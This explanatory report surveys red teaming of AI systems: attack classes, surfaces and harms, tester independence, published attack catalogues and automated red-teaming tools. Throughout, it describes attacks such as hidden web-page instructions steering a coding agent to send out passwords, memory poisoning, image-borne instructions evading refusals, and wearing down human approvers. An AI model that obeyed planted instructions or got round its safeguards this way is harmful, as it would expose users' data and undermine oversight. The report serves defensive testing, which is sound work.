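# Red-teaming coverage and independence for AI systems: how attack classes are tracked and what third-party testing adds

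## What is red teaming, and what do coverage and independence mean?

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find failures before others do. AI developers do this before a release and often again afterwards. The attackers may try to get a chatbot to help with a weapon, to trick an agent (an AI system that uses tools and works through many steps on its own) into leaking a file, or to find an ordinary software flaw in the product around the model. Their findings help the developer fix the system, decide whether to release it, and write the system card, a report published with the model that describes its tests and safeguards.

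Permission is part of the definition of red teaming because the actions look the same with or without it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that getting into a computer system by an unexpected route, or writing a working attack on a software flaw, is routine in an authorised test and harmful outside one. A model cannot easily distinguish the two, so Anthropic expected its 2026 model Fable 5 to block such work until the company had better ways of giving access to known good actors.

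Anyone who reads the results of a red-teaming exercise will want to know its coverage and the testers' independence. Coverage describes what share of the relevant kinds of attack, points of entry and harms has been tested, and how thoroughly. Independence describes how free testers are from the developer's influence over their choice of tests, access, payment and publishing.

### Benchmarks, capability evaluations and attacks

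A benchmark gives every model the same fixed questions and scores the answers in the same way, while a red team changes its questions depending on what the system does. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, tried both in a small pilot, along with a trial by ordinary users. In one task, a chatbot was supposed to discuss television series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for withholding private or dangerous information. For the benchmark-style test, NIST sent prepared questions, such as who a character's love interests are. It told the red teamers to use any conversation they liked to make the chatbot reveal the plot or withhold harmless facts. The ordinary users wanted to learn about a show.

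On a risk scale that runs to 10, the television chatbot scored 2.3 with prepared questions, 3.6 with red teamers and 4.3 with ordinary users. A meal-planning application scored 6.3, 3.4 and 2.8 on the same tests. Prepared questions alone would have made the chatbot look safer, and the meal planner riskier, than the other two tests suggested. One application per task is far too few to rank the methods.

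*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, argues against relying on benchmarks alone because a benchmark measures only harms that somebody had thought of when writing it. When a model gains a new ability, such as persuading people by voice, there may be no benchmark for the harm yet, and a red team has to work out what the harm would look like. Benchmarks do make it easy to compare models, which red teaming does not. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) acknowledges that red teaming on its own gives neither the probability of a harmful answer nor its severity. OpenAI uses the findings to build larger sets of test questions.

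A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that testers often miss flaws, especially when they have little access or few resources, and that results depend on who is on the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use.

Capability evaluations, unlike red teaming, measure what a model can do when nothing holds it back. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, deals largely with capability evaluations and leaves red-team testing out of scope. Red teams test a model's refusals, but in a capability evaluation a refusal is a nuisance because it hides what the model knows. Capability testers may therefore rewrite their prompts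 to avoid refusals or ask for a version of the model without safeguards.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are one model in two configurations, underwent both kinds of test. Anthropic measured cyber capability on Mythos 5, without Fable 5's safeguards, and found it far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 at skills like developing exploits. Fable 5's safeguards detect cyber requests and pass them to Opus 4.8, so it performs about as well as the older model on those tasks. Internal and external red teams then attacked these safeguards. The results of these attacks matter more when the model behind the safeguards is more capable, because an attacker gains more by breaking them.

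### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A safeguard is anything that stops harmful use of a model. The British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards into three types. System safeguards keep people who have access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep people who would misuse it from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two types working as new attacks appear. System safeguards include refusals that a model has learned in training and classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that check requests or answers and block those they flag as harmful.

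A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A task-specific jailbreak unlocks a single harmful task, while a universal jailbreak unlocks most or all of them in a domain such as biology or hacking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on Anthropic's defence of that name, explains that universal jailbreaks are the greater worry because complex scientific processes have many steps and a novice cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Someone with a universal jailbreak can get detailed answers about every step, reliably enough not to need an expert to check them.

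However, there is no agreed cut-off for "universal". *Constitutional Classifiers* requires success on the vast majority of queries in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares models from several developers, requires an attack success rate above 75% in at least one misuse domain. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve a stated goal under stated conditions. A technique that worked 70% of the time would not meet that threshold, though it might still be useful to an attacker. Anyone reporting "no universal jailbreaks" therefore needs to state the definition they used.

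In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, while in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. Someone else plants instructions in material that the AI system reads, so that the system follows them instead of the user's instructions. Prompt injection works because language models often fail to separate the instructions they should follow from the text they should only process.

### Class, surface and harm

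Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix an error. The assistant can read web pages and run code. It looks up the error and opens a page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to collect the passwords on the programmer's machine and send them to the attacker. The assistant follows the instruction by running code that sends the passwords.

This attack can be classified in three ways. Its attack class, the group of attacks that work in a similar way, is prompt injection. Its attack surface, the place where the attacker reached the system, is a web page. Its harm domain, the kind of damage, is data theft. Each can change without the others changing. The attacker could hide the same instruction in a comment in a code file, a different surface, where a defence that cleans up web pages would not stop it. Or the attacker could instruct the assistant to delete the programmer's work,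 which changes the harm domain. If the programmer types a jailbreak into the chat window to obtain malware, all three change.

Ten attack classes, six surfaces and five harm domains make 300 combinations. Many make no sense, but too many remain to test them all, so a team has to choose. A statement such as "we tested for prompt injection" doesn't specify which surfaces or harm domains the tests covered. One of Anthropic's system cards lists prompt-injection tests by surface, with a separate entry for coding.

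Blocking one attack does not stop other attacks of the same class. The coding assistant's developer could block the attacker's page within the hour, but another page would work just as well. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, and advise testers to record the class and each specific attack separately. Published lists of attacks and flaws in computer security already make a similar distinction.

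Red teams can easily overlook attack surfaces that have little to do with the model. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about red teaming in computer security. None of the AI papers reported scanning for or exploiting ordinary software flaws, and none of the computer-security papers reported an attack on an AI component. Both kinds of testing matter in a real product. In one of Microsoft's cases, a team that only wrote prompts would have missed an outdated component in a video-processing application built on generative AI. An attacker could have exploited it with a specially made video file to gain access to internal resources.

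Microsoft's scheme records the system, the actor, the technique, the weakness and the impact. The actor can be an attacker or an ordinary user, and Bullwinkel and colleagues play both. One of the ordinary users they play is in distress and asks a chatbot for advice. They think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who was not looking for it.

### Who does the testing

The developer's own team usually tests the product first, since it knows the product and can work on it before outsiders are allowed to see it. Microsoft's red team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The team only finds problems, and the product teams fix them.

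Red teaming is partly automated. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one model attacks a target model and a judge model assesses the result. An automated attacker isn't limited by fatigue. In Anthropic's internal tests of Fable 5, the attacker had 400 turns to complete a cyber task and could "rewind" whenever a safeguard blocked it, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that judge models assess simple matters like hate speech well but do less well on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, for which the researchers had to ask human experts.

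Developers also hire outside specialist firms or offer bounties, which are rewards for anyone who finds a qualifying flaw. The public bounty on Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts, which found two task-specific jailbreaks and no universal one. Competitions attract similar participants, and NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* recommends them for assessing how secure current systems are. Non-profit evaluators such as METR, known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete, study capabilities more often than safeguards.

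Governments also test AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in November 2023, attacks safeguards using automated methods and in-house jailbreaking experts, according to its *Our Research Agenda*. It tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), runs general capability tests and coordinates national-security assessments of cyber, chemical and biological abilities, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

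The remaining group is researchers who attack a released product on their own initiative. Strictly speaking, this is not red teaming, because the owner has not given permission. But they look for the same failures, so a record of what people have tested would be incomplete without their work.

### OpenAI's three forms of outside assessment

Not all outside testing involves an attack. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three other ways in which the company uses outsiders:

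- In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation applies its own methods to an early version of the model. For GPT-5 the subjects included offensive cyber skills, planning of laboratory work, and scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims. Testers in biology and cybersecurity had versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's reasoning.
- In a methodology review, outsiders check OpenAI's experiments instead of running their own. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The question was whether a malicious actor could retrain it into something dangerous, and few bodies outside the big laboratories have the equipment to find out. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for the suggestions it turned down.
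- In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in a survey. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biologists worked through scenarios of their own with a version that refuses nothing, then scored how far it would help an expert and how far a novice.

OpenAI distinguishes these assessments from red teaming because their purposes differ. Red teaming stress-tests particular safeguards in detail and supplies data for new evaluations, whereas the assessments confirm or add to the evidence behind OpenAI's claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

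The distinction makes sense, but OpenAI has not always drawn it the same way. A year earlier, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) counted scientists as external red teamers when they judged how well the o1 models designed biology experiments. Under the later scheme, their work looks much more like expert probing. "External red teaming" may therefore refer to quite different work in two system cards, so it is worth checking whether anybody attacked a safeguard.

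### From war games to GPT-4

Red teaming takes its name from military exercises in which a red force plays the enemy. Computer security adopted the term for teams that attack a working organisation as a realistic adversary would, under agreed rules of engagement. Sinha and colleagues credit that field with developing its methods over decades. When Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, the team looked for conventional security holes and for doctored inputs that could fool older machine-learning systems.

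Red teaming of language models grew quickly in 2022. DeepMind researchers had one language model write attacks on another, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its models by hand. OpenAI began using external red teams that year for its image generator DALL-E 2, and testers found "visual synonyms" that got past the block on sexual images. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI had outside experts test the model on the natural sciences, cybersecurity and its capacity to act autonomously and seek power. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* describes that testing as largely qualitative, with risk areas OpenAI had picked beforehand. In October 2023 a US executive order defined AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in collaboration with the developer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI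 Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* objected that this definition arguably included bounties, automated scanning and other methods that security professionals keep separate.

### External and independent

An external tester is a person or body outside the developer, but not necessarily independent of it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest, which is plausible. But by their own account, OpenAI's internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test, and OpenAI decides which version of the model the experts see.

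*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, replaces the two-way split with a scale. First-party evaluation is done in-house, second-party evaluation under contract, and third-party evaluation independently of the developer. Many of the assessors OpenAI calls "third party" would be second parties on this scale, because they sign agreements with the company on confidentiality and publication. According to *FLARE-AI*, independent evaluation draws on a wider pool of testers, provides broader coverage, responds quickly to new problems and avoids conflicts of interest.

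Even a scale is a little too simple for describing independence, because a tester can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. A government institute does not depend on the developer's fees but needs its cooperation to test a model before release. A hired firm may get deep access but need the developer's permission to publish. An uninvited researcher chooses the tests and has no obligations to the company, but can test only the released product.

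## How do organisations decide which attacks must be tested?

Organisations usually start by describing the system and its tools. They then name the likely attackers, list the possible harms and the parts of the system that could be attacked, choose attack techniques, and rank the possible attacks by likelihood and damage. In *AI security testing*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), most of this work comes before anyone runs a test.

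### From the system to the tests

Suppose the coding assistant that leaked its user's passwords can also edit the project's files, call outside tools such as a bug tracker, keep notes between sessions, and ask the programmer to approve risky commands. The description of the system should include these abilities along with opening web pages and running code, because each gives an attacker something to reach or misuse. OWASP advises testers to list the agents, tools, data sources and trust boundaries (the points where material from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system).

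Which attacks are worth testing also depends on what the model can do. Base64 is a common way of writing data as letters and digits. A small model that can't read it won't obey an instruction encoded in it, so Bullwinkel and colleagues think that trying encoded attacks on such a model would probably waste resources. A larger model may well be able to read it. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 models, the larger ones were also generally better at following users' instructions, which may make them easier to jailbreak.

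The next step is to list the people who might cause or suffer harm. A programmer might ask the assistant to write malware. An outsider might plant instructions in a web page or contribute a doctored file to the project, and someone might tamper with a tool before the programmer installs it. A well-meaning programmer might lose a day's work to a badly chosen command. There is good evidence that some people use coding assistants maliciously. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that 80% had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The share might differ among all banned accounts, because the researchers included only those with enough detail to classify.

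Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend listing the harms before considering attack methods, then working backwards to the routes an attacker could take. They argue that this makes a team more likely to find problems that matter in the real world. The harms depend on how people use the system. The same language model could help someone write fiction or summarise patients' records, and a failure with the records could do far more damage. In an example from OWASP, a user persuades a car dealer's chatbot to quote a price that might be legally binding. For the coding assistant, the list would include stolen passwords, deleted work, insecure code that reaches customers, and working malware.

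The surfaces include anything that carries text or data into the system: the user's messages, retrieved documents, the output of tools, and messages from other agents. One surface can be much weaker than another. When Microsoft's red team tested a model that accepts text and images, the model usually refused to produce illegal content when asked in text, but often complied when the instructions were in an image. OWASP also counts human oversight as a surface. An attacker can try to rush or confuse the person who approves an agent's actions, or send so many requests that the person stops reading them.

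Bullwinkel and colleagues favour testing simple techniques because real attackers mostly use them. Some attacks in the research literature instead use a model's internal values to calculate an input that will make it misbehave. These attacks need a lot of computing and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. Simple techniques can do serious damage when combined. In one operation, Microsoft's testers used handwritten prompt injections to find out which internal functions an application had and to make it write a script that ran them. They then used the script to extract private user data. OWASP adds that testers should run single messages and long conversations separately, since a model that refuses on the first turn may comply by the tenth.

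Ranking attacks requires estimates of both likelihood and damage. OWASP tells testers to assume that attackers already know the attack, so one they can type straight into the chat window is likely. The likelihood of a planted instruction depends on whether the attacker can get it into the material the system reads without anyone noticing. To judge the damage an agent could do, OWASP considers how much the agent does on its own and whether the effect lasts into later sessions, spreads to other agents, or can be undone.

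Rarity alone is not a good enough reason to leave an attack out of testing. In the Anthropic study, only 54 of the 832 accounts used a model for lateral movement, which means going from machine to machine inside a network after breaking in. A team that ranked techniques by frequency alone would have put lateral movement near the bottom. Yet those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4 on Anthropic's 100-point scale, against 46.8 for the whole group.

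### A matrix for the coding assistant

The team can now set attack classes against surfaces and decide which combinations it must test. For the coding assistant, the result might look like this, with a dash where a combination makes little sense:

| Attack class | Chat window | Project files | Web pages | Outside tools | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Mandatory | If time allows | – | – | – |
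| Prompt injection | If time allows | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | – |
| Memory poisoning | If time allows | Mandatory | Mandatory | If time allows | – |
| Bypassing permission checks | If time allows | – | – | Mandatory | – |
| Deceiving the programmer | – | – | – | – | Mandatory |
| Ordinary software flaws | – | If time allows | If time allows | Mandatory | – |

Nine of the 30 cells are mandatory, for different reasons. Testing for jailbreaks in the chat window is mandatory because the developer forbids malware and some users will certainly ask for it. Testing for prompt injection is mandatory wherever outsiders can write something that the assistant reads, because they don't need an account, the programmer may not notice the attack, and the assistant can reach passwords. Such attacks have already happened. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a security company's guide,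 cites the compromise of Amazon Q, a coding assistant with more than 950,000 installs, and EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract data without the victim clicking on anything.

In memory poisoning, the attacker gets the assistant to save a planted instruction in its notes. Testing this attack is mandatory for files and web pages because the damage continues after the session ends.

The permission check needs its own test, without the model. OWASP advises sending forged tool calls directly to the part of the system that grants access. If the only barrier is an instruction telling the model not to delete files, a successful injection can bypass it. Conventional security testers should also examine the tools, because they have the same kinds of flaws as other software. Testing approval requests is mandatory because the programmer's approval may be the last safeguard against an irreversible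 command.

Another team could reasonably fill in the matrix differently. The matrix for an assistant without web access would have one fewer column. If only a company's own staff could edit the project files, injection through those files would still be possible, but testing for it would be less urgent.

Organisations also need to define what "mandatory" testing involves. OWASP recommends that teams set minimum criteria before they start: which layers of the system they will test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. Testers should first confirm that each control works under normal conditions, because otherwise they can't tell whether an attack defeated the control or the control never worked. OWASP treats any untested category as a finding to report. Teams need statistics to decide how many attempts each cell requires.

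### What the published lists contain

A team that fills in the rows from memory will probably forget some. Several organisations publish lists of attacks or risks that can help, but the lists differ in what they count as an entry.

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, maintains ATLAS. MITRE (2023) describes it as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, drawn from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. A tactic is a stage of an attack, such as gaining access to a model, and a technique is a way of carrying out that stage. In one case study, an attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system caused losses of over $77 million. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general.

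OWASP publishes two top-ten lists. In August, OWASP (2026) released the third version of its list for applications built on language models. OWASP (2025) released its first list for agentic applications the previous December. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), gives each type of attack on machine learning an identification number.

| List | Unit | Made for | Leaves out |
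|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique that serves a tactic | Assessing threats, red teaming, reporting real attacks | Failures without an attacker; much conventional hacking, which ATT&CK covers |
| OWASP list for language models | A ranked risk | Developers, architects and security managers | Many risks of models that act on their own; anything below tenth place |
| OWASP list for agents | A risk specific to agents | Teams that build and secure agents | Risks of a model that is only a component |
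| NIST taxonomy | A type of attack, grouped by what it violates | A common language for standards and guides | Failures without an attacker; how much risk to accept |

The lists overlap, as the hidden instruction on the web page shows. In ATLAS, the attack involves at least two techniques, prompt injection and exfiltration through an agent's tools. In OWASP's list for language models, it is prompt injection made worse by "excessive agency", meaning the assistant had more permissions or freedom than it needed. In the agentic list, it would count as "agent goal hijack". In NIST's taxonomy, it is indirect prompt injection, which appears under availability, integrity and privacy. A team that tested only this attack could mark entries in all four lists as tested, so its coverage might seem broader than it was.

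Organisations can also define the same term differently. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's definition of prompt injection includes input from a legitimate user that makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend. NIST lists prompt injection under misuse as well. Both definitions cover much of what other testers call jailbreaking. Someone who reads that a product "passed prompt-injection testing" therefore needs to know which list the testers used.

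The lists are also updated at different rates. ATLAS grew from 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) to 101 and 77 by August 2026, according to *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the security company Expel. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. A claim that a team "covered ATLAS" therefore means little without the version. NIST's current edition dates from March 2025 and has less than a page on the security of agents.

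ATLAS can help with ranking because MITRE grades the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if researchers have made it work in an academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has succeeded in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Users can filter the list by grade. A team short of time could start with the realized techniques, then add any others that would cause severe damage.

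OWASP ranks its entries directly, and in 2026 it checked its experts' votes against incident records for the first time. The security company Invicti reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for a quarter.

The most informative differences between the expert vote and the incident record concerned prompt injection and misinformation. The experts ranked prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have missed the top ten. OWASP suggests that security teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few successful attacks reach the public databases. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if the attack were less common than experts believe. Misinformation, where a model gives false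 but convincing answers, ranked near the top on incidents and near the bottom in the vote, and finished seventh. A team that copies OWASP's order into its own plan is therefore adopting mostly the judgement of security practitioners, who may pay less attention to failures that need no attacker.

### Describing a whole attack

An entry such as "jailbreak" names a technique but not who would use it or what would happen next. Microsoft's scheme adds this information by covering the system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact. Microsoft's red team also matches tactics and techniques to ATLAS or ATT&CK where it can, and records the procedure, which is the exact steps needed to repeat the attack.

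In one operation, the system was an advanced language model and the actor was a scammer. The testers jailbroke the model so that it would try to talk people into a scam, and connected it to software that let it hold a spoken conversation. They recorded the weakness as insufficient safety training and the impact as possible financial loss or identity theft for the victim. The ATLAS entries for this operation cover access to the model and the jailbreak, and would be the same if the scammer had used the model to write an insulting poem. Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the impact because that is what makes the case worth testing.

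Their work on more than 100 products also suggests questions that a matrix of attacks and surfaces can leave out, such as how a model behaves in different languages. When they tested Phi-3.5 in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, its refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, although Microsoft had done the later stage of training only in English. They don't assume the same would hold for languages with less training data, and they note that what counts as harmful can vary between cultures.

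Organisations also have to decide how to test harms that have no clear pass mark. A conventional software flaw is usually reproducible and easy to explain, but when a model gives a harmful answer, the team may not know how often the prompt would produce it, why it did, or whether everyone would agree that it was harmful. For this reason, when Microsoft's testers looked for gender bias in an image generator, they sent each prompt 50 times, without specifying anyone's gender, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Teams that choose to test such harms have to allow for this extra work.

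Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attacking and fixing. They don't expect any system to become unbreakable, so they aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. A fix can introduce new risks, which the next round of testing has to include. The study presents five cases and gives no failure rates across the 100 products, so it is more useful as advice on method than as evidence of how common each weakness is.

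### How a developer's policy sets the scope

Before testers can report a failure, somebody has to decide what the system should refuse. For cyber attacks on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has published that decision in unusual detail. It trains the model's classifiers to distinguish four categories of request:

- Prohibited use includes ransomware and other malware, moving stolen data to an attacker's machines, and sabotage of power or water systems. These requests help attackers far more than defenders, and Anthropic intends to block them all.
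- High-risk dual use covers work that is legitimate only with authorisation, such as penetration testing, developing exploits and breaking out of the isolated environments that contain software. Anthropic blocks it for now.
- Low-risk dual use tends to help defenders. Examples are scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, but still blocks a large share as a safety margin.
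- Benign use includes debugging, installing patches, analysing logs and taking malware apart to see how it works. Anthropic does not mean to block any of this.

A red team can turn these categories into pass and fail conditions. Fable 5 fails if it gives testers ransomware or a working exploit, but probably not if it scans a public website for them. It also fails if it refuses to debug ordinary code, and a team that counts only successful attacks will miss that.

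One boundary between high-risk and low-risk requests depends on what other companies release. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, because finding them would give attackers something new. If a competitor releases a model that can find them, the same request moves from high-risk to low-risk. Testers therefore need to compare their results with what other models could do at the time. Anthropic makes the same comparison in its draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

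Anthropic also says these classifiers don't cover fraud and scams without malware, cheating in games, solving captchas or stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some of these activities, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. Microsoft's talking scammer used no malware, so it would probably fall outside the cyber policy. A team that tested only against that policy would have no reason to look for such a scam, so someone would have to check that another policy and set of tests covered it.

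Techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts, are out of scope. Anthropic publishes these prompts itself, so an attacker gains nothing by extracting them. OWASP ranks "hidden context exposure", which includes leaked system prompts, eighth on its 2026 list because it has in mind companies that put passwords or details of their tools in the hidden text. Invicti reports that OWASP advises them to assume attackers can read everything there. A company that builds a product on Claude and hides a password in its own instructions should test for leaks, even though Anthropic excludes them from its own scope.

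### Known attacks and missing harms

A fair objection to lists is that they record attacks somebody has already seen, so a new kind of attack won't be on them. Guru and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They matched 13,873 actions by the banned accounts to ATT&CK, and every one fitted an existing category. However, ATT&CK had no entry for the feature that set the most dangerous attackers apart. These attackers had built systems in which an AI agent linked the stages of an attack and decided what to do next without a human.

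The clearest case was a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The attackers received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. A tester who tried those 30 techniques one at a time could finish the list without testing the combination that made the campaign dangerous. The perfect fit with ATT&CK is weaker evidence of its coverage because the researchers had selected accounts whose activities they could map to it.

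MITRE has since responded by releasing a version of ATT&CK with new techniques that target or use AI, described in its *Updates* (2026). The release came in October, 11 months after Anthropic disrupted the campaign. Monthly updates to ATLAS should shorten such delays, but an attack can be listed only after it has occurred or a researcher has invented it.

The other part of the objection is that lists made by security specialists neglect social and organisational harms. This is largely true of ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy. The latter excludes failures that occur without an attacker, such as inaccurate answers. In Microsoft's test for gender bias, the only ATLAS technique the team could record was access to the model, which any user has. The team described the bias in its own words, under "weakness" and "impact".

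OWASP's lists do better because they include misinformation and "human-agent trust exploitation". The second appears in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a page from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry. But harms that develop slowly in an organisation are hard to fit into any list of attacks. Suppose a company's programmers come to trust the coding assistant and gradually stop reviewing its work. Insecure code then reaches customers without any attack. A tester can find out in an afternoon whether a flood of approval requests wears a programmer down, but the company would need to watch real users for weeks to see whether a whole team stops checking.

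The usual reply is that a list is only a minimum, to which a team adds open-ended testing. OWASP's guide includes an exercise in which testers receive a goal, such as stealing data, and pursue it by any route over several sessions. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that individual frameworks are often too restrictive, and they encourage other teams to use only the helpful parts of their own scheme.

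This reply is convincing only if the open-ended testing happens. Testing the nine mandatory cells in the coding assistant's matrix could easily take all the time before a release, since there is always another variation to try. A sensible plan would reserve some days for testers who are given a harm to cause but no list of attacks to follow. If they find a new route, the team can add it to the matrix for the next round and submit it to MITRE so that other teams can test for it.

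## How can a team tell what it has missed?

When a team has finished the nine mandatory cells of the coding assistant's matrix, it knows nothing about the cells it skipped or about attacks that have no row. Good results elsewhere can't make up for this, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, express the point as an inequality. Take the share of scenarios in which a system withstands the best attacks of one class, and call it the system's survival in that class. Then:

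lowest survival among the tested classes ≥ lowest survival among all classes

Measured robustness equals the system's actual robustness if the tests include the attack class the system handles worst. If the tests leave that class out, they can overstate robustness but never understate it.

Suppose the team tests three attack classes, and the assistant survives 99%, 97% and 95% of the scenarios in them. The team reports 95% as its worst result. But in a fourth class that nobody tested, the assistant would survive only 40%, so that is the true worst result. Running more tests in the first three classes would make those figures more precise, but it wouldn't bring the reported worst result closer to 40%. Even if the team tested the fourth class, reporting only the average of all four, about 83%, would hide the 40% result.

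The inequality assumes that testers attack each class as well as anyone could. If they don't, the figures for the tested classes are also too high. Even the lowest figure overstates how well the system resists an attacker who can switch between classes. Suppose attacks from the three tested classes break one, three and five scenarios out of 100, and no scenario is broken by more than one class. An attacker who tries all three classes then breaks nine.

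The gap can be large. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to one technique, turn injection, the model survived in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could also have used turn injection, so it evidently had not made full use of it.

### Counting techniques with AutoPI

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) proposes that teams judge coverage by the classes of attack they have tried, because the number of possible prompts is unlimited. It describes PIAtlas, a catalogue that sorts prompt injections only by how the attacker constructs the text, not by where they arrive or what the attacker wants. The catalogue's six classes, which include obfuscation and social engineering, divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Damianakis and Psounis also built AutoPI, an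 automated red teamer that works through PIAtlas to find many different ways of breaking an agent.

For each scenario, AutoPI first tries a standard injection. An attacker model then writes one injection for each of 132 sub-techniques, including one the researchers added. When one of these fails, a judge model diagnoses why, and the attacker model writes up to three new versions using the same sub-technique. AutoPI stops at the first success and makes at most 529 attempts per scenario.

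The researchers compared AutoPI with three other automated attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 949 scenarios in which an agent does simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The agent ran on Qwen3.6-35B, a model with downloadable weights. CtH trains its attacker in advance by reinforcement learning, and PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance. AutoDojo needs no training but can't run on the office tasks. A technique counted as covered if at least one injection that used it succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the techniques in each successful injection three times without knowing which attacker had written it, and a label counted if it was given at least twice.

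| Attacker | Scenarios broken, with similar computing | Techniques covered, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep of the catalogue | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, only reworking the standard injection | 68.2% | 20 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |

CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full sweep but covered ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of CtH's successful attacks contained a claim of authority. A developer who chose CtH for having the highest success rate would learn little about how the agent handles instructions in another language or inside fiction, both of which worked for AutoPI. AutoPI also missed three techniques that worked for at least one other method.

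AutoPI's lead may be smaller than it appears. Its makers score it with the same catalogue that guides its search, so it should do well. Coverage also rises with the number of successes counted. When Damianakis and Psounis took 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5. They also measured, without the catalogue, how much the attackers' texts differed. AutoPI led on the scenarios that the standard injection could not break, but PIMiner equalled or beat it over all scenarios.

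The evidence that a sweep finds more kinds of weakness is good for one model on one benchmark, but only suggestive beyond that. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI succeeded in six of 97 scenarios and covered five of the six classes, while CtH succeeded in five and covered four classes. On IPI Arena, a benchmark with only 41 scenarios, PIMiner and CtH showed more techniques than AutoPI for the same number of successes.

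A full score on PIAtlas would also leave much of the coding assistant's matrix empty. AutoPI only writes text, and the benchmark specifies where the text goes and what harm it should cause. A team that covered all 34 techniques on web pages would have filled only one cell.

### Red teamers that look for variety

Automated attackers that are rewarded only for success tend to repeat whatever worked before. Training a model on these repetitive attacks can weaken it. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added attacks to a model's training, most of them built on two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

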